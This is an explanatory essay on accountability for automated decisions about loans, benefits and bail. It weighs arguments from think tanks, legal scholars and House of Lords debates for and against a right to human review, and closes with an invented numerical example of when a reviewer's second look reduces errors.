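# Accountability for automated decisions and the case for a right of human review

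## Automated decisions, errors and human review

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit payment or a bank account. Banks, employers and public bodies use it because it is fast and cheap, and because at some tasks it is more accurate than the staff who did them before. It also produces errors, such as refusing a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it or triggering a fraud investigation of an honest claimant. People in the same jobs make the same mistakes, and did so long before computers existed. Both sides of the dispute over human review accept that machines and people make mistakes. They disagree about whether a machine's error gives the person affected a right to have a human review the case.

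### The argument in policy debates

In April 2019 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argued to Reuters against holding algorithms to a higher standard than people. He said that doing so implies automated decisions are "inherently less trustworthy or more dangerous than human ones", which he denied. He thought it would only stigmatise AI and discourage people from using it.

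Wallace and Castro (2018) had already set out this reasoning in *The Impact of the EU's New Data Protection Regulation on AI*. They criticized the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, for giving people a right in some circumstances to human review of significant decisions that software makes alone. They argued that human decisions are often less accurate and more biased, and that people are worse "black boxes" than algorithms because they lie, misremember, and sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with what they did. They also argued that a qualified person needs longer to make sense of a more complex model's output, so a duty of review burdens the systems that do what people cannot. Firms would respond by using cruder models or none. Wallace and Castro concluded that scrutiny should depend on how serious a decision is, regardless of whether a person or software makes it.

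The demand for equal treatment counts against a right of review that only people refused by machines would hold, but it leaves open whether everyone should have one. In its press release for the same paper, ITIF (2018) asked the EU to remove the right to human review of algorithmic decisions and, in the next item, to make rights to review and explanation "technology-neutral". A technology-neutral right of review would keep the right and extend it to people whom a loan officer turned down. Castro (2022) applied the same reasoning to disclosure in *Testimony Before the DC Committee on Government Operations and Facilities*, arguing that if organisations tell people too little about decisions, lawmakers should impose a duty to disclose on all of them, whether they use a computer or a clerk.

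The same think tank also conceded a good part of the other side's case. In *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, New and Castro (2018) compared a loan officer, who handles a few applications a week, with a flawed algorithm that misjudges hundreds a week across a bank branch. Such errors are correlated because they share a cause, so they affect many people. New and Castro accepted that the greater risk warrants more regulatory scrutiny, but added that human procedures can also fail on a large scale, as when banks lent to people with little or no proof of income before the 2008 crisis. They wanted a regulator to oversee the organisation that runs the algorithm rather than a person to reread the files.

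The clearest example of the reply comes from the House of Lords, where peers spent the winter of 2024–25 debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which allowed solely automated decisions in more circumstances. The bill has since become law, and EPIC (2026), a US privacy group, has commented on the UK regulator's draft guidance. The argument rests mostly on two stories Lord Kamall told in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*. In the first, an airport scanner let him through to the gate area, but a second scan barred him from the flight. For two hours, four or five members of staff could not tell him why, and the airline later explained that a flag had gone off in its system. In the second, an online bank promised him an answer within 48 hours, took two weeks, and then refused him an account with a message that the law did not oblige it to give a reason. He asked his colleagues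 to imagine the same message from a health service app.

The case for human review does not depend on machines erring more often than people. Kamall's complaint would stand even if the airline's software made fewer mistakes than its gate staff, because he had no one to turn to who knew the reason for the decision and could change it. Other peers ask for such a person in Hansard's *House of Lords* (2025). Viscount Camrose, for the Conservative opposition, wants people to have recourse to someone "who both understands their problem and is able to do something about it", and Viscount Colville wants an end to "computer says no". In the United States, Consumer Reports (2025) similarly called for a right to correct and appeal consequential decisions, and Senator Markey cites a worker who received only automated emails when trying to appeal.

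The one amendment Camrose pressed to a vote would have required AI systems used in automated decisions to have due regard to five principles, including accountability and "contestability and redress". It lost by 79 votes to 112, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The vote is weak evidence of opinion on human review, because Lord Vallance, for the government, objected to running a second set of principles alongside data protection law but agreed that anyone who reconsiders an automated decision must have the authority and competence to change it. He said the regulator's guidance already required this.

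### Who decides, who approves and who reviews

An **automated decision** is one that software reaches with no meaningful human involvement. For example, a woman asks her bank for £5,000, and software pulls her credit file, estimates how likely she is to default, and compares the estimate with a cut-off. If the bank then sends a refusal that nobody there has considered, the decision is automated. The same software, with the same estimate, would be **decision support** if a loan officer saw the estimate on his screen, read the file, perhaps rang her about a gap in her earnings, and made up his own mind.

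A *right of human review* lets the bank automate the decision but requires a person to reconsider it if she asks. It differs from a *right to a human decision*, which would require a person to decide her case in the first place.

The phrase "a human in the loop" blurs this further because it covers several different jobs. The loan officer in the second version is a decider. He has the score and whatever else he can find out, and the quality of the result depends on how he combines them. Baroness Freeman, who used to oversee online tools that help patients and doctors choose cancer treatments, gave the Lords an example of this going well. In Hansard's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024), she describes a doctor who notices that a tool's questions left out a patient's frailty, so trusts its output less and looks at the patient. A decider can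 make that correction only if he knows what the tool leaves out.

A process can require a person to approve every decision with a click without requiring them to think about it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the term "gate" for any person whose contribution a process cannot run without. This includes both a loan officer who considers each application and a clerk who just clicks. They argue that a gate can be involved in every decision without overseeing any of them. A witness before the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee said that some people spend three to five seconds on such checks, and called the arrangement "quasi-automation" (openparliament.ca). Under the definition of an automated decision given above, a refusal approved with such a click is still automated.

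The system decides without the reviewer, who steps in afterwards and only if someone asks. Baum and Laux call a person who can redirect a process that would otherwise continue by itself a "switch", and they argue that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate. Their scheme fits appeals only loosely, though. The after-the-fact oversight they have in mind is the daily log or the weekly audit, which changes how the system treats future cases, whereas a reviewer on appeal reopens one person's past case.

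It matters in practice which of these jobs a law or a company has in mind. The UK government says human involvement is meaningful when someone actively reviews a decision, with discretion to alter it, before it takes effect. The decision then no longer counts as solely automated, so the safeguards for automated decisions, including human review on request, no longer apply. An organisation therefore has an incentive to install an approver and call the involvement meaningful. Baroness Kidron backed an amendment in Grand Committee to stop organisations from adding "trivial human elements" to escape the rules.

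A bank that employs approvers pays them to check every application, so Wallace and Castro's "tax" is heavy. The tax could be quite light for a bank that instead employs reviewers to check only the decisions applicants contest, unless most of the people it refuses ask for a review.

### Kinds of error

The bank can make two kinds of error with the woman's application. A *wrongful refusal* is a decision not to lend to someone who should have had the loan, and a *wrongful approval* is a decision to lend to someone who should not. (Wrongful refusal can also include other adverse decisions, such as a closed account or an unfounded suspicion. Lord Clement-Jones, citing the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the Lords that a government algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud and error.) These errors are also called "false positives" and "false negatives",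 but which is which depends on what the system is looking for. A 2022 article by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton uses "false positive" for a harmless mole that a doctor takes for cancer, and later for a loan to someone likely to default. The plainer names are less likely to confuse readers, because a positive result is bad for the patient but good for the borrower.

The mole example also shows why counting errors can be misleading. Suppose a dermatologist and a piece of software are each right 90% of the time but make different mistakes. Debevoise & Plimpton suggest taking a biopsy whenever either of them suspects cancer. This raises the *error rate*, the share of all decisions of a given kind that are wrong by a stated standard, because it leads to more needless biopsies. But patients are better off because fewer cancers are missed, and a missed cancer can kill, while a needless biopsy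 is a nuisance.

Complaints usually come from people wrongly refused a loan, since those wrongly approved have the money. The bank discovers a wrongful approval when the payments stop, but a wrongful refusal may leave no trace because, as Debevoise & Plimpton point out, the bank cannot know whether someone it turned down would have repaid. This weakens New and Castro's argument that banks need little outside pressure to fix bad lending algorithms because both kinds of error lose them money. Both do, but only the bad debts show up in the accounts. New and Castro themselves accept that the incentive may be missing where the harm falls mostly on the person judged, as with a prisoner wrongly denied parole.

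In cases like the prisoner's, a complaint may be the only sign of an error. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, define contestability as the ability to challenge a decision effectively, and they value it partly because challenges can expose systemic errors. However, appeals come almost entirely from people who were refused, and not all of them appeal, so the *reversal rate*, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers change, is not an estimate of the error rate.

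The woman who says the bank was wrong to refuse her may mean several different things. She may mean that the file contains a false fact, such as a default that belongs to someone with the same name. She may mean that the facts are right but the rule was misapplied, for example because the bank's policy counts a pension as income and the software left it out. She may mean that the prediction was mistaken and she would have repaid. Or she may disagree with a judgement on which reasonable people differ, such as whether the bank ought to lend to anyone with a short credit history.

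A reviewer's chances of correcting an error depend on the kind of error. She can correct a false fact by checking a document, but to correct a misapplied rule she has to know the policy. She cannot see the future any more than the software can, so whether her guess is more accurate than its prediction is an empirical question. A contestable judgement, such as Debevoise & Plimpton's example of who deserves a job interview, has no correct answer to check against. The firm objects to rules implying that whenever a person and a machine disagree, the machine is wrong. It also cites a case from David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, in which one kidney patient scores 9.542 and another 9.541. It is hard to say why preferring the second patient would be an error.

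Baroness Freeman met the same difficulty when she asked for public bodies to publish how well their systems work. She chose the word "efficacy" because "accuracy" might be hard to define for some systems, and she suggested checking how often a system gives the same outcome as a human assessor, such as 95% or 60% of the time. That figure is useful, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. If the assessor is wrong in one case out of ten, a system that always agrees with the assessor will be wrong in the same cases.

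### Accountability

Correcting an error is different from being accountable for it. *Accountability* is a duty on an identifiable person or body to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences if the explanation is inadequate. For the refused loan, the bank might have to justify its decision to a court, which could order compensation. At the airport Kamall described, there were plenty of people, but nobody was both obliged and able to explain the decision. As far as he reported, the airline faced no consequences.

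New and Castro's proposal does contain all the parts. The operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the algorithm, must have controls for checking the system and correcting harmful results. A regulator judges whether the operator acted negligently or with intent to harm, and penalties rise accordingly. The proposal puts the duty on operators rather than the developers who write the software, because operators make the most important decisions about how it affects people. This is a form of *institutional oversight*, which checks a whole system through testing, audit or approval without reopening individual cases. The operator gives its explanation to the regulator and need not give it to the woman who wanted £5,000. The regulator could fine her bank and have the model repaired while she still has no loan. If a reviewer granted her the loan on appeal, the fault could remain and affect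 later applicants.

There is disagreement over how much of this private companies owe, compared with public bodies. Baroness Hamwee told the Lords that people's relationship with the state matters more than their relationship with any commercial organisation, "even Amazon". A refused borrower can at least try another bank, whereas a benefit claimant has nowhere else to apply. In the same debate, Lord Knight asked why a bill on automated decisions should cover only public authorities when private employers were using such systems to hire, manage and fire people.

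## Arguments for and against a right to a human decision

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued against a right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He focused on people's dealings with the state, where the case for such a right should be strongest. He considered four possible grounds: that people decide more accurately across the whole population, that the person affected has an interest in taking part and giving reasons, that the state owes people a certain quality of reasoning, and that automation harms society at large. He found none of them sufficient and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

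His hardest case comes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check. The check had flagged her by mistake, and the error was discovered only because one person took the trouble to look into it. Most people instinctively feel that Taylor had a right to that person's attention.

Huq argues that a right to *some* human involvement would change nothing, because people already choose the data a system learns from and the outcome it predicts. The right must instead require a person to step in after the software has classified someone, so much of what he calls a right to a human decision is more precisely a right of human review. *The right to human decision* (2026) separates three proposals that governments have endorsed: a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right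 to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a right to keep machines out of some kinds of decision. Most of Huq's objections concern review after the machine's decision, and not all of them apply to the opt-out or the ban.

### Accuracy across the population

American courts judge a procedure's accuracy by whether it keeps errors at an acceptable level over all cases, and they do not promise each person a correct result. If that is what a right to accuracy means, it favours whichever procedure errs less. Huq thinks this will usually be the software for tasks that both people and software can do, though studies have to settle that task by task. He cites research on domestic violence arraignments which found that the share of released defendants who offended again could fall from 20% to 10% if an algorithm chose whom to release.

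He takes more seriously the worry that errors fall unevenly on different races. But that unevenness can be measured in several ways, and mathematicians have shown that a system generally can't equalise all these measures across races at once. Going back to human decision-makers doesn't remove the problem either, and may produce the same uneven pattern with more errors in total.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to what they call the "Awful Human Argument", the view that machines should decide because people decide so badly. They think it compares "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones". Software can use only what someone has turned into data, and leaving out the rest changes the decision. A college could admit students with perfect consistency by using grades and test scores alone, but colleges also want applicants with unusual experience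 and a balanced class, and they trade these aims off as they go. In sentencing, a model can estimate whether a defendant will offend again, but it cannot settle how much that should count. Although there is a correct answer to whether he committed the crime, there may be none to how long he should spend in prison, in which case nobody can say that the machine's answer is more accurate.

They also find some merit in human inconsistency, because it keeps a single prejudice from reaching everyone.

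The two sides are closer than they look. Huq also wants machines kept out of decisions that have a moral component or offer nothing measurable to predict, and Solove and Matsumi quote him on it. They disagree about how many decisions are like that. The point about data is somewhat dated, since language models now process letters and case notes as well as numbers. The point about weights still holds, because someone with authority still has to decide how much a claimant's hardship should count.

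Their essay is awkward support for a right of review, though, because they report that people defer to software, overlook its mistakes, and depart from it in ways that make the result worse. If so, when a decision requires a lot of moral judgement, it is more sensible to have a person make it from the start than to have one review it at the end.

### Taking part and giving reasons

A person may value taking part in a decision even when it doesn't change the outcome. Huq doubts that this justifies a right. Meeting a hurried official can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger goes through your failings and may dislike you. An automated decision avoids this encounter. He suspects that the demand for a human is "little more than an aesthetic preference" that the next generation may not share.

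Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, he points to eBay's automated system for settling disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. This is weak evidence, since heavy users of eBay are more likely both to have disputes and to return, and a dispute over a purchase is not much like one over a disability benefit. His stronger point is that some claimants now wait years for a human decision and might prefer a prompt automated one.

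The legal scholar Frank Pasquale gives the most direct reply in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021). Due process is the constitutional guarantee that the state will follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. Pasquale argues that in all but trivial or routine cases, due process should include a chance to explain one's case, a judgment by a human, an explanation of that judgment, and an appeal. He starts from *Goss v. Lopez*, in which the US Supreme Court held that schools must explain the evidence even to pupils facing a suspension of ten days or less, and let them give their side.

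He concedes that, as far as he knows, no highest court has ruled on whether a human must do the listening. He infers the requirement from the fact that all the cases involved humans. This is a weak reading of the law, because the judges had no alternative to consider. His better argument is that whoever takes away a person's income should be able to understand what it is like to be without one. To show how much weight he gives this, he imagines a state that offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a machine-learning program read their social media and end their benefits without appeal. He would forbid the deal even if some calculation showed that claimants came out ahead.

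Pasquale draws here on Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that judgment in a democracy should be *role-reversible*, meaning that those who judge should also be subject to judgment by the same process. A juror can tell the defendant that we have all imposed the rule on ourselves and that it happens to apply to him this time, and the defendant can think that he might have been the juror. A machine can never be in the defendant's position. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson hold that role-reversibility matters even if it does nothing for accuracy, so comparing error rates cannot refute their argument.

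The reversal fits a jury well. It fits a benefits office less well, since the senior official there may never need to claim benefits, and it hardly fits a bank, whose lending rules are not ones that citizens impose on themselves. Huq admits that he may have no complete response to the related claim that the law's authority over citizens depends on letting them take part in person, but he doesn't find it compelling. On this point the two sides seem to have run out of arguments and hold different convictions.

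Taylor's case is different, because she had information that the system lacked, and her taking part would have changed the result. Huq accepts this and asks what would happen if everyone in her position could appeal. He worries first that reviewers would add more errors than they removed. The federal sentencing guidelines were a very simple algorithm, and in 2005 the Supreme Court freed judges to depart from them. Differences between judges then rose sharply, in some places almost doubling, and some studies found that racial disparities rose too. Probation officers who overrode risk scores also made the predictions less accurate.

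He then considers a right that only people who have lost something could use. The Catherine Taylors, who deserve the benefit, would appeal, but so would the people he calls Elizabeth Taylors, who don't deserve it, and the reviewer has no easy way to tell them apart. Each undeserving winner may take money that a needy claimant could have had. In a bail case, a mistaken reversal may lead to a violent crime.

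Most of this evidence concerns a different kind of error from the one Taylor complained about. A probation officer who overrides a risk score is replacing one prediction with another, and a judge who departs from the guidelines is exercising discretion over punishment. Taylor's complaint was that the record was false, which a clerk could check by comparing two files. The sentencing figures fall far short of showing that such a check does more harm than good.

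The Michigan unemployment agency's fraud-detection system, MiDAS, is a better comparison. According to Huq's Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, the software flagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and roughly 85% of them were not. When people worked with the system, about 44% of the accusations were false. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) puts the figure for the software alone at 93%. Huq remarks that 44% is not much better than flipping a coin, but it is also about half the software's rate. The people may have had easier cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what they contributed.

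Huq has two further objections to hearing Taylor's reasons. The first is that the law often fixes in advance which facts matter, which leaves a claimant with nothing new to say. But the recorded facts may be wrong. If eligibility depends on income and the file shows the wrong income, the claimant can point out the error, and a fixed list of relevant facts makes that claim easier to check. Huq's second objection is that if the software is missing a fact that matters, the agency should add it for everyone instead of correcting cases one at a time. The agency should add it, but that would help later applicants while Taylor still needs housing.

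He says that a mistake alone does not establish a legal or moral wrong. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, knowing that they will convict some innocent people, and the question for Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her. The analogy is a strange choice because courts also hear appeals, partly because they risk convicting innocent people.

The Psyche essay's point about who appeals is harder to answer. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams because of the pandemic and estimated grades for 175,000 students from coursework and past data. Students could not appeal the predictive part. The essay argues that an individual right of appeal might have made the grades less fair. Richer families are better placed to appeal, and some of them would win higher grades than their children deserved. Appeals would also correct some errors against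 well-off pupils, but nobody appeals a grade that is too high, so if the model favoured pupils at wealthy schools, their inflated grades would stand.

The second half of this argument is sound wherever only people who lose out complain. The first half is a conjecture, unsupported by figures, about who would appeal, and whether it holds depends on how the appeal works. For example, a school could appeal on behalf of all its pupils, or an exam board could re-examine every grade close to a boundary without waiting for a request.

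### The quality of the state's reasoning

Some people object to automated decisions, even correct ones, because they think the state should act on reasons. Huq replies that the state often gives no reasons, as when police officers stop people in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He adds that software does have reasons behind it, which its designers settled when they chose the data and the goal.

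But those are reasons for having such a system, and the woman who was refused £5,000 can't learn from them which entry in her file counted against her. The Global Campus of Human Rights, a network of universities, reads the right to an effective remedy in the European Convention on Human Rights as implying a reasoned, individual decision that the person can contest. This is a good argument for requiring an explanation but a weaker one for requiring a human, since software might be able to produce the explanation.

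A related complaint is that statistics about other people are no basis for treating someone as an individual. Huq examines this complaint with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, so its owner, who is out, believes that the screen is blue now. A friend walks past, sees blue, and believes the same. Only the friend's belief depends on what the screen is actually showing. If the screen was in fact another colour, the owner was merely unlucky, but something has gone wrong with the friend, perhaps with her eyesight.

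Huq concludes that statistical evidence is fine for predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court, but a poor basis for holding someone responsible for a past act. If the state punishes people based on statistics, their own conduct does not affect whether they are punished, so the threat of punishment cannot deter them. He thinks this objection does not apply to most of the state's uses of machine learning, because most of them are predictions. Michigan's system, which he does not discuss here, is an exception because it used a predictive tool to accuse people of fraud they had supposedly already committed.

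### Wider effects and the well-calibrated machine

Automated decisions are cheap, so a state that relies on them can make more of them, and the organisations that hold the data gain power over everyone else. Huq shares this concern but doubts that an individual right would remedy it, because it leaves scattered and often vulnerable people to correct the imbalance one case at a time. He points to privacy law as a warning, because people give up their data for small immediate rewards when the law lets them consent.

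The human rights lawyer Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), describes a right that partly meets this objection. Human rights belong to everyone, people cannot sign them away, and states must respect them and protect them against companies. A human right to a human decision would not depend on each claimant's readiness to fight for it. Shany argues that such a right is emerging. Lawmakers have defended it as a way to protect dignity and participation and to guard against discrimination and unaccountable power. Versions of it exist in French law from 1978, the GDPR, a Chinese law of 2021 and an African Union treaty that took effect in 2023.

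Some versions of the right ban certain automated decisions, some let people opt out, and others give them an appeal, so states have not yet agreed on one right. Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, also looks mostly at how lawmakers have justified the right so far rather than offering a new theory to justify it. He shows that many governments reject Huq's conclusion, but not where Huq's reasoning fails. In the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, he accepts that not every preference for dealing with people deserves to be a right.

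Huq proposes a right to a *well-calibrated* machine decision. He uses the term more broadly than statisticians, who call a model calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the borrowers it rates at a 20% risk of default do default. At a minimum, he would require that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet the industry's usual performance standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for further work.

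Under the right Huq proposes in the Psyche essay, a claimant could ask whether the designers had built a system that was bound to make many errors, and whether those errors fell mainly on vulnerable groups. The designers would have to justify their choices by comparison with the best technology available, but the claimant could not demand that anyone reopen her file. Huq would enforce the right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, and Huq's *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State* (2020) adds regulation before a system goes into use and group lawsuits afterwards.

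Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review, argues that people should therefore have a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. He wants governments to test, validate and repeatedly audit their systems, and he expects that people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision. The researcher Ben Green, who is far more sceptical of these systems, also wants to move oversight from individual reviewers to institutions.

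Audits of this kind would be worth having, but it is odd to call them a right of the claimant. An auditor could find that the system that refused her is among the best in the world without answering her complaint that it used somebody else's record. "Better" also needs a standard. Solove and Matsumi's objection applies again to contested judgements such as the length of a prison sentence, because people have to agree on what a good decision is before they can calibrate a system to it.

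### The cost of a hearing

American courts decide how much procedure the state owes someone using a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. A court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost. Put crudely, an extra safeguard is worth having if the reduction in the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm an error does, exceeds the cost of the safeguard.

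Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argues that this test gives the wrong result for software. A claimant who wants to show that a computer misapplied the rules may need an expert to read the code, and a court that looks at one case counts the whole cost of the expert but only a tiny part of the benefit. Suppose the expert costs $60,000 and has an even chance of finding a mistake, and the claimant stands to lose $3,000. The expected gain is $1,500, so a court will refuse the expert. But if the same mistake would affect 5,000 claimants and the agency would correct it for all of them, the expected gain from the same $60,000 is $7.5 million.

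In *Goss*, full hearings for the nine suspended pupils would have cost little, but the Court considered the cost of giving one to every pupil suspended in future. Each hearing would have cost money again, whereas Citron argues that once a programmer has corrected a piece of code, the correction costs almost nothing to repeat. One of her examples is Colorado's benefits system, which unlawfully applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. One patient's successful challenge could have exposed a fault that affected many others.

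This weakens Huq's contrast between correcting single cases and repairing systems, because with software a single case can lead to a repair of the whole system. Huq grants only that individual cases may help with diagnosis, and he could answer that an audit would find the same fault without waiting for a patient with a lawyer to bring a case. But auditors and officials have to know where to look. Citron observes that officials may well study a program that failed to keep a terrorist off a plane, but probably won't study one that flags a four-year-old. People whom a system has wrongly refused have more reason than its owners to look for such errors.

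Citron's argument depends on two conditions. Somebody must require the agency to correct the fault for everyone, or the $7.5 million never materialises. The fault must also be one that a programmer can find and fix. The systems Citron studied mostly applied rules that people had written. A model that has learned from data may contain no faulty line to correct, and retraining it can change other people's results, so correcting the error for the second claimant is no longer nearly free.

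Citron proposes other safeguards besides hearings. Hearing officers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. She would teach them about this bias and require them to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Agencies would test the software on invented cases before launch and whenever policy changed, and systems would keep an *audit trail*, a record of the facts and rules behind each step. The audit trail may matter most, because without it neither the claimant nor the officer knows what to challenge.

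### Who answers for the decision

These arguments don't settle who has to answer for a decision, which was Lord Kamall's complaint at the airport. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they could foresee and control what it would do. A machine that keeps learning in use may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Blaming them would then be unfair, and since there is no point in blaming the machine, nobody is responsible.

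This problem concerns blame more than accountability. A legislature can require an agency to explain its decisions and pay for its mistakes whether or not anyone there could have foreseen them, much as the law makes employers pay for harm their staff do at work. Many of the systems used to refuse benefits do not learn in use anyway, and Huq stresses that people chose their rules or their data. If no one answers for such a refusal, it is probably because no one was given that job. Pasquale cites a warning from Joanna Bryson and others that companies could use robots as "liability shields".

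An organisation can also use a person to deflect blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person similarly protects the system and its makers by absorbing the blame. A clerk is in this position if they have five seconds to approve each refusal, cannot see how the software reached it, and must sign the letter. A badly written right of review would create many such jobs, giving claimants someone to complain about while the people who bought and configured the system escaped scrutiny.

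Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers make this mistake because they seldom say what the human in the loop is for. They list nine jobs, of which the most familiar is correction. This includes adapting a sound general answer to an unusual case. For example, a system may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor has to notice that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness. But a person may also take over when the system breaks down, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, bear liability, slow the process down, or merely keep a job. A lawmaker may reasonably want some of these even if they make the system less accurate.

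They also warn against what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", the mistaken assumption that adding a person to a machine adds the person's strengths. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person and a machine together have faults of their own, and may be as slow as a person and as inflexible as a machine. The three disagree about how far to trust algorithms and take no common position on whether a human should be involved at all.

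Their list shows that Huq's evidence about overrides cannot settle the matter, because that evidence covers only one of the nine jobs. The list also creates a problem for anyone who defends review by citing all nine, because a reviewer who is there to comfort people may correct nothing, and the qualities needed to explain a decision to an angry claimant are not obviously those needed to spot a faulty prediction.

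### If the machine is more accurate

Suppose a benefits office's software is wrong in 4 cases out of 100 and its staff, working alone, in 8. A right to have staff decide each case from the start would then double the errors for those who used it, so its defenders need a strong enough reason for it. They have one for contested judgements, where these error rates are meaningless because people cannot agree on what counts as an error. Another is role-reversible judgment, the idea that whoever judges a person should also be open to being judged in the same way. Its defenders openly accept the extra errors, and their case is plausible when the state wants to send someone to prison but much weaker when a bank turns down a loan.

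A human reviewer starts from the software's answer and considers whatever the claimant adds, rather than replacing the software. We therefore cannot tell from the figures of 4 and 8 whether review would improve decisions. It would do so only if the reviewer corrected more wrong decisions than she spoiled right ones. Taylor's ground for the right holds on that condition, and it is strongest for false records and misapplied rules and weakest for predictions.

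The claim to an answer does not depend on that condition. The 4 people the software got wrong need someone with the duty to explain the decision and the power to change it. The other 96, or at least those who were refused, also have a claim to an explanation, because without it they cannot tell whether the software got their case right. Greater accuracy may even strengthen Citron's argument for letting individual cases expose faults in the system, because an office whose software is right 96% of the time has little reason to look for its errors.

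## When a second look reduces errors

The following example, whose figures are all invented, shows when a reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. An office sends out 100,000 refusals a year. Its software gets 5,000 of them wrong, and staff deciding the same cases without it would get 10,000 wrong.

### Reviewing every refusal

Say the office has a person look again at every refusal. Her *catch rate*, *d*, is the share of the wrong decisions put before her that she corrects. Her *false override rate*, *f*, is the share of the right decisions put before her that she wrongly changes. She leaves some of the software's errors in place and adds some of her own:

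errors after review = 5,000 × (1 − *d*) + 95,000 × *f*

Suppose a reviewer checks 100,000 refusals made by software, of which 5,000 are wrong. If she corrects half the errors and wrongly reverses 2% of the right refusals, 2,500 of the software's errors remain and she adds 1,900. The total is 4,400, or 600 fewer than before. If she wrongly reverses 5% of the right refusals, she adds 4,750 errors and the total rises to 7,250. This can happen even if she is careful, because there are 19 right refusals for every wrong one, which gives her 19 times as many chances to add an error as to correct one.

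Review reduces errors only if 5,000*d* is greater than 95,000*f*, so *d*/*f* must exceed 19. For any error rate *e*, the ratio must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*. The required ratio rises as the software improves, reaching 99 at an error rate of 1%. For the office's staff, who are wrong 10% of the time, it is 9. The reviewer who catches half the errors and spoils 5% of the right decisions has a ratio of 10, so she would slightly improve the staff's decisions (from 10,000 errors to 9,500) but make the software's much worse. On accuracy alone, the case for reviewing every decision is therefore stronger when people make the decisions than when more accurate software does, provided the reviewer is equally good at checking both.

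Her 7,250 errors are still fewer than the 10,000 the staff would have made. An office that replaced its staff with software and an error-prone reviewer could therefore accurately report an improvement without noticing that the software would make fewer errors alone.

The calculation above treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval as equally bad. If a wrongful refusal does *w* times as much harm, the ratio need only exceed 19/*w*. With *w* at 2, the threshold is 9.5, and the same reviewer's ratio is just above it. So the case for checking every benefit refusal may depend on how much worse it is to leave a family without income than to pay a family that does not qualify, which error rates do not measure.

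### Letting people ask

Under a right of human review, the people who were refused choose which cases the reviewer sees. If 30% of the wrongly refused and 2% of the rightly refused ask for a review, she receives 3,400 requests, 1,500 from the first group and 1,900 from the second. The reviewer who did so much harm when she read every file (*d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.05) now corrects 750 errors and adds 95, which leaves 4,345 errors. That is fewer than the more careful reviewer left after reading all 100,000 files.

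Review now reduces errors if 1,500*d* exceeds 1,900*f*, which means *d*/*f* need only be above about 1.27. Even a reviewer who tossed a coin, with a ratio of 1, would raise total errors only to 5,200. The bar is very low mainly because wrongly refused applicants are more likely to ask for review, so 44% of the refusals that reach the reviewer are wrong, compared with 5% of all refusals.

Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that litigants have information about a tribunal's mistakes, and that appeals use that information cheaply because the higher court hears only some of the cases.

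The argument fails if people don't know whether the decision was wrong. The threshold is 19 multiplied by the share of the rightly refused who ask and divided by the share of the wrongly refused who ask. If both groups ask at the same rate, the threshold is 19 again. A claimant whose letter lists wages she never earned knows that something is wrong, but a borrower whom the software rates a poor risk may have no idea whether the rating is mistaken. Explaining refusals therefore helps to make review accurate, whether or not people deserve an explanation. The number of people who ask just in case also matters. For the reviewer with a ratio of 10, the gain disappears once about 16% of the rightly refused ask.

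In the example, approving everyone who asked for a review would raise errors to 5,400, even though nearly half of them are right. Once word got round, many more people who had been rightly refused would ask too. This limits how far the reviewer can treat the request itself as evidence of an error. Edward Schwartz criticised Shavell for assuming that appeal judges look only at what happened at trial and infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. Shavell (1996) defended the assumption in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*.

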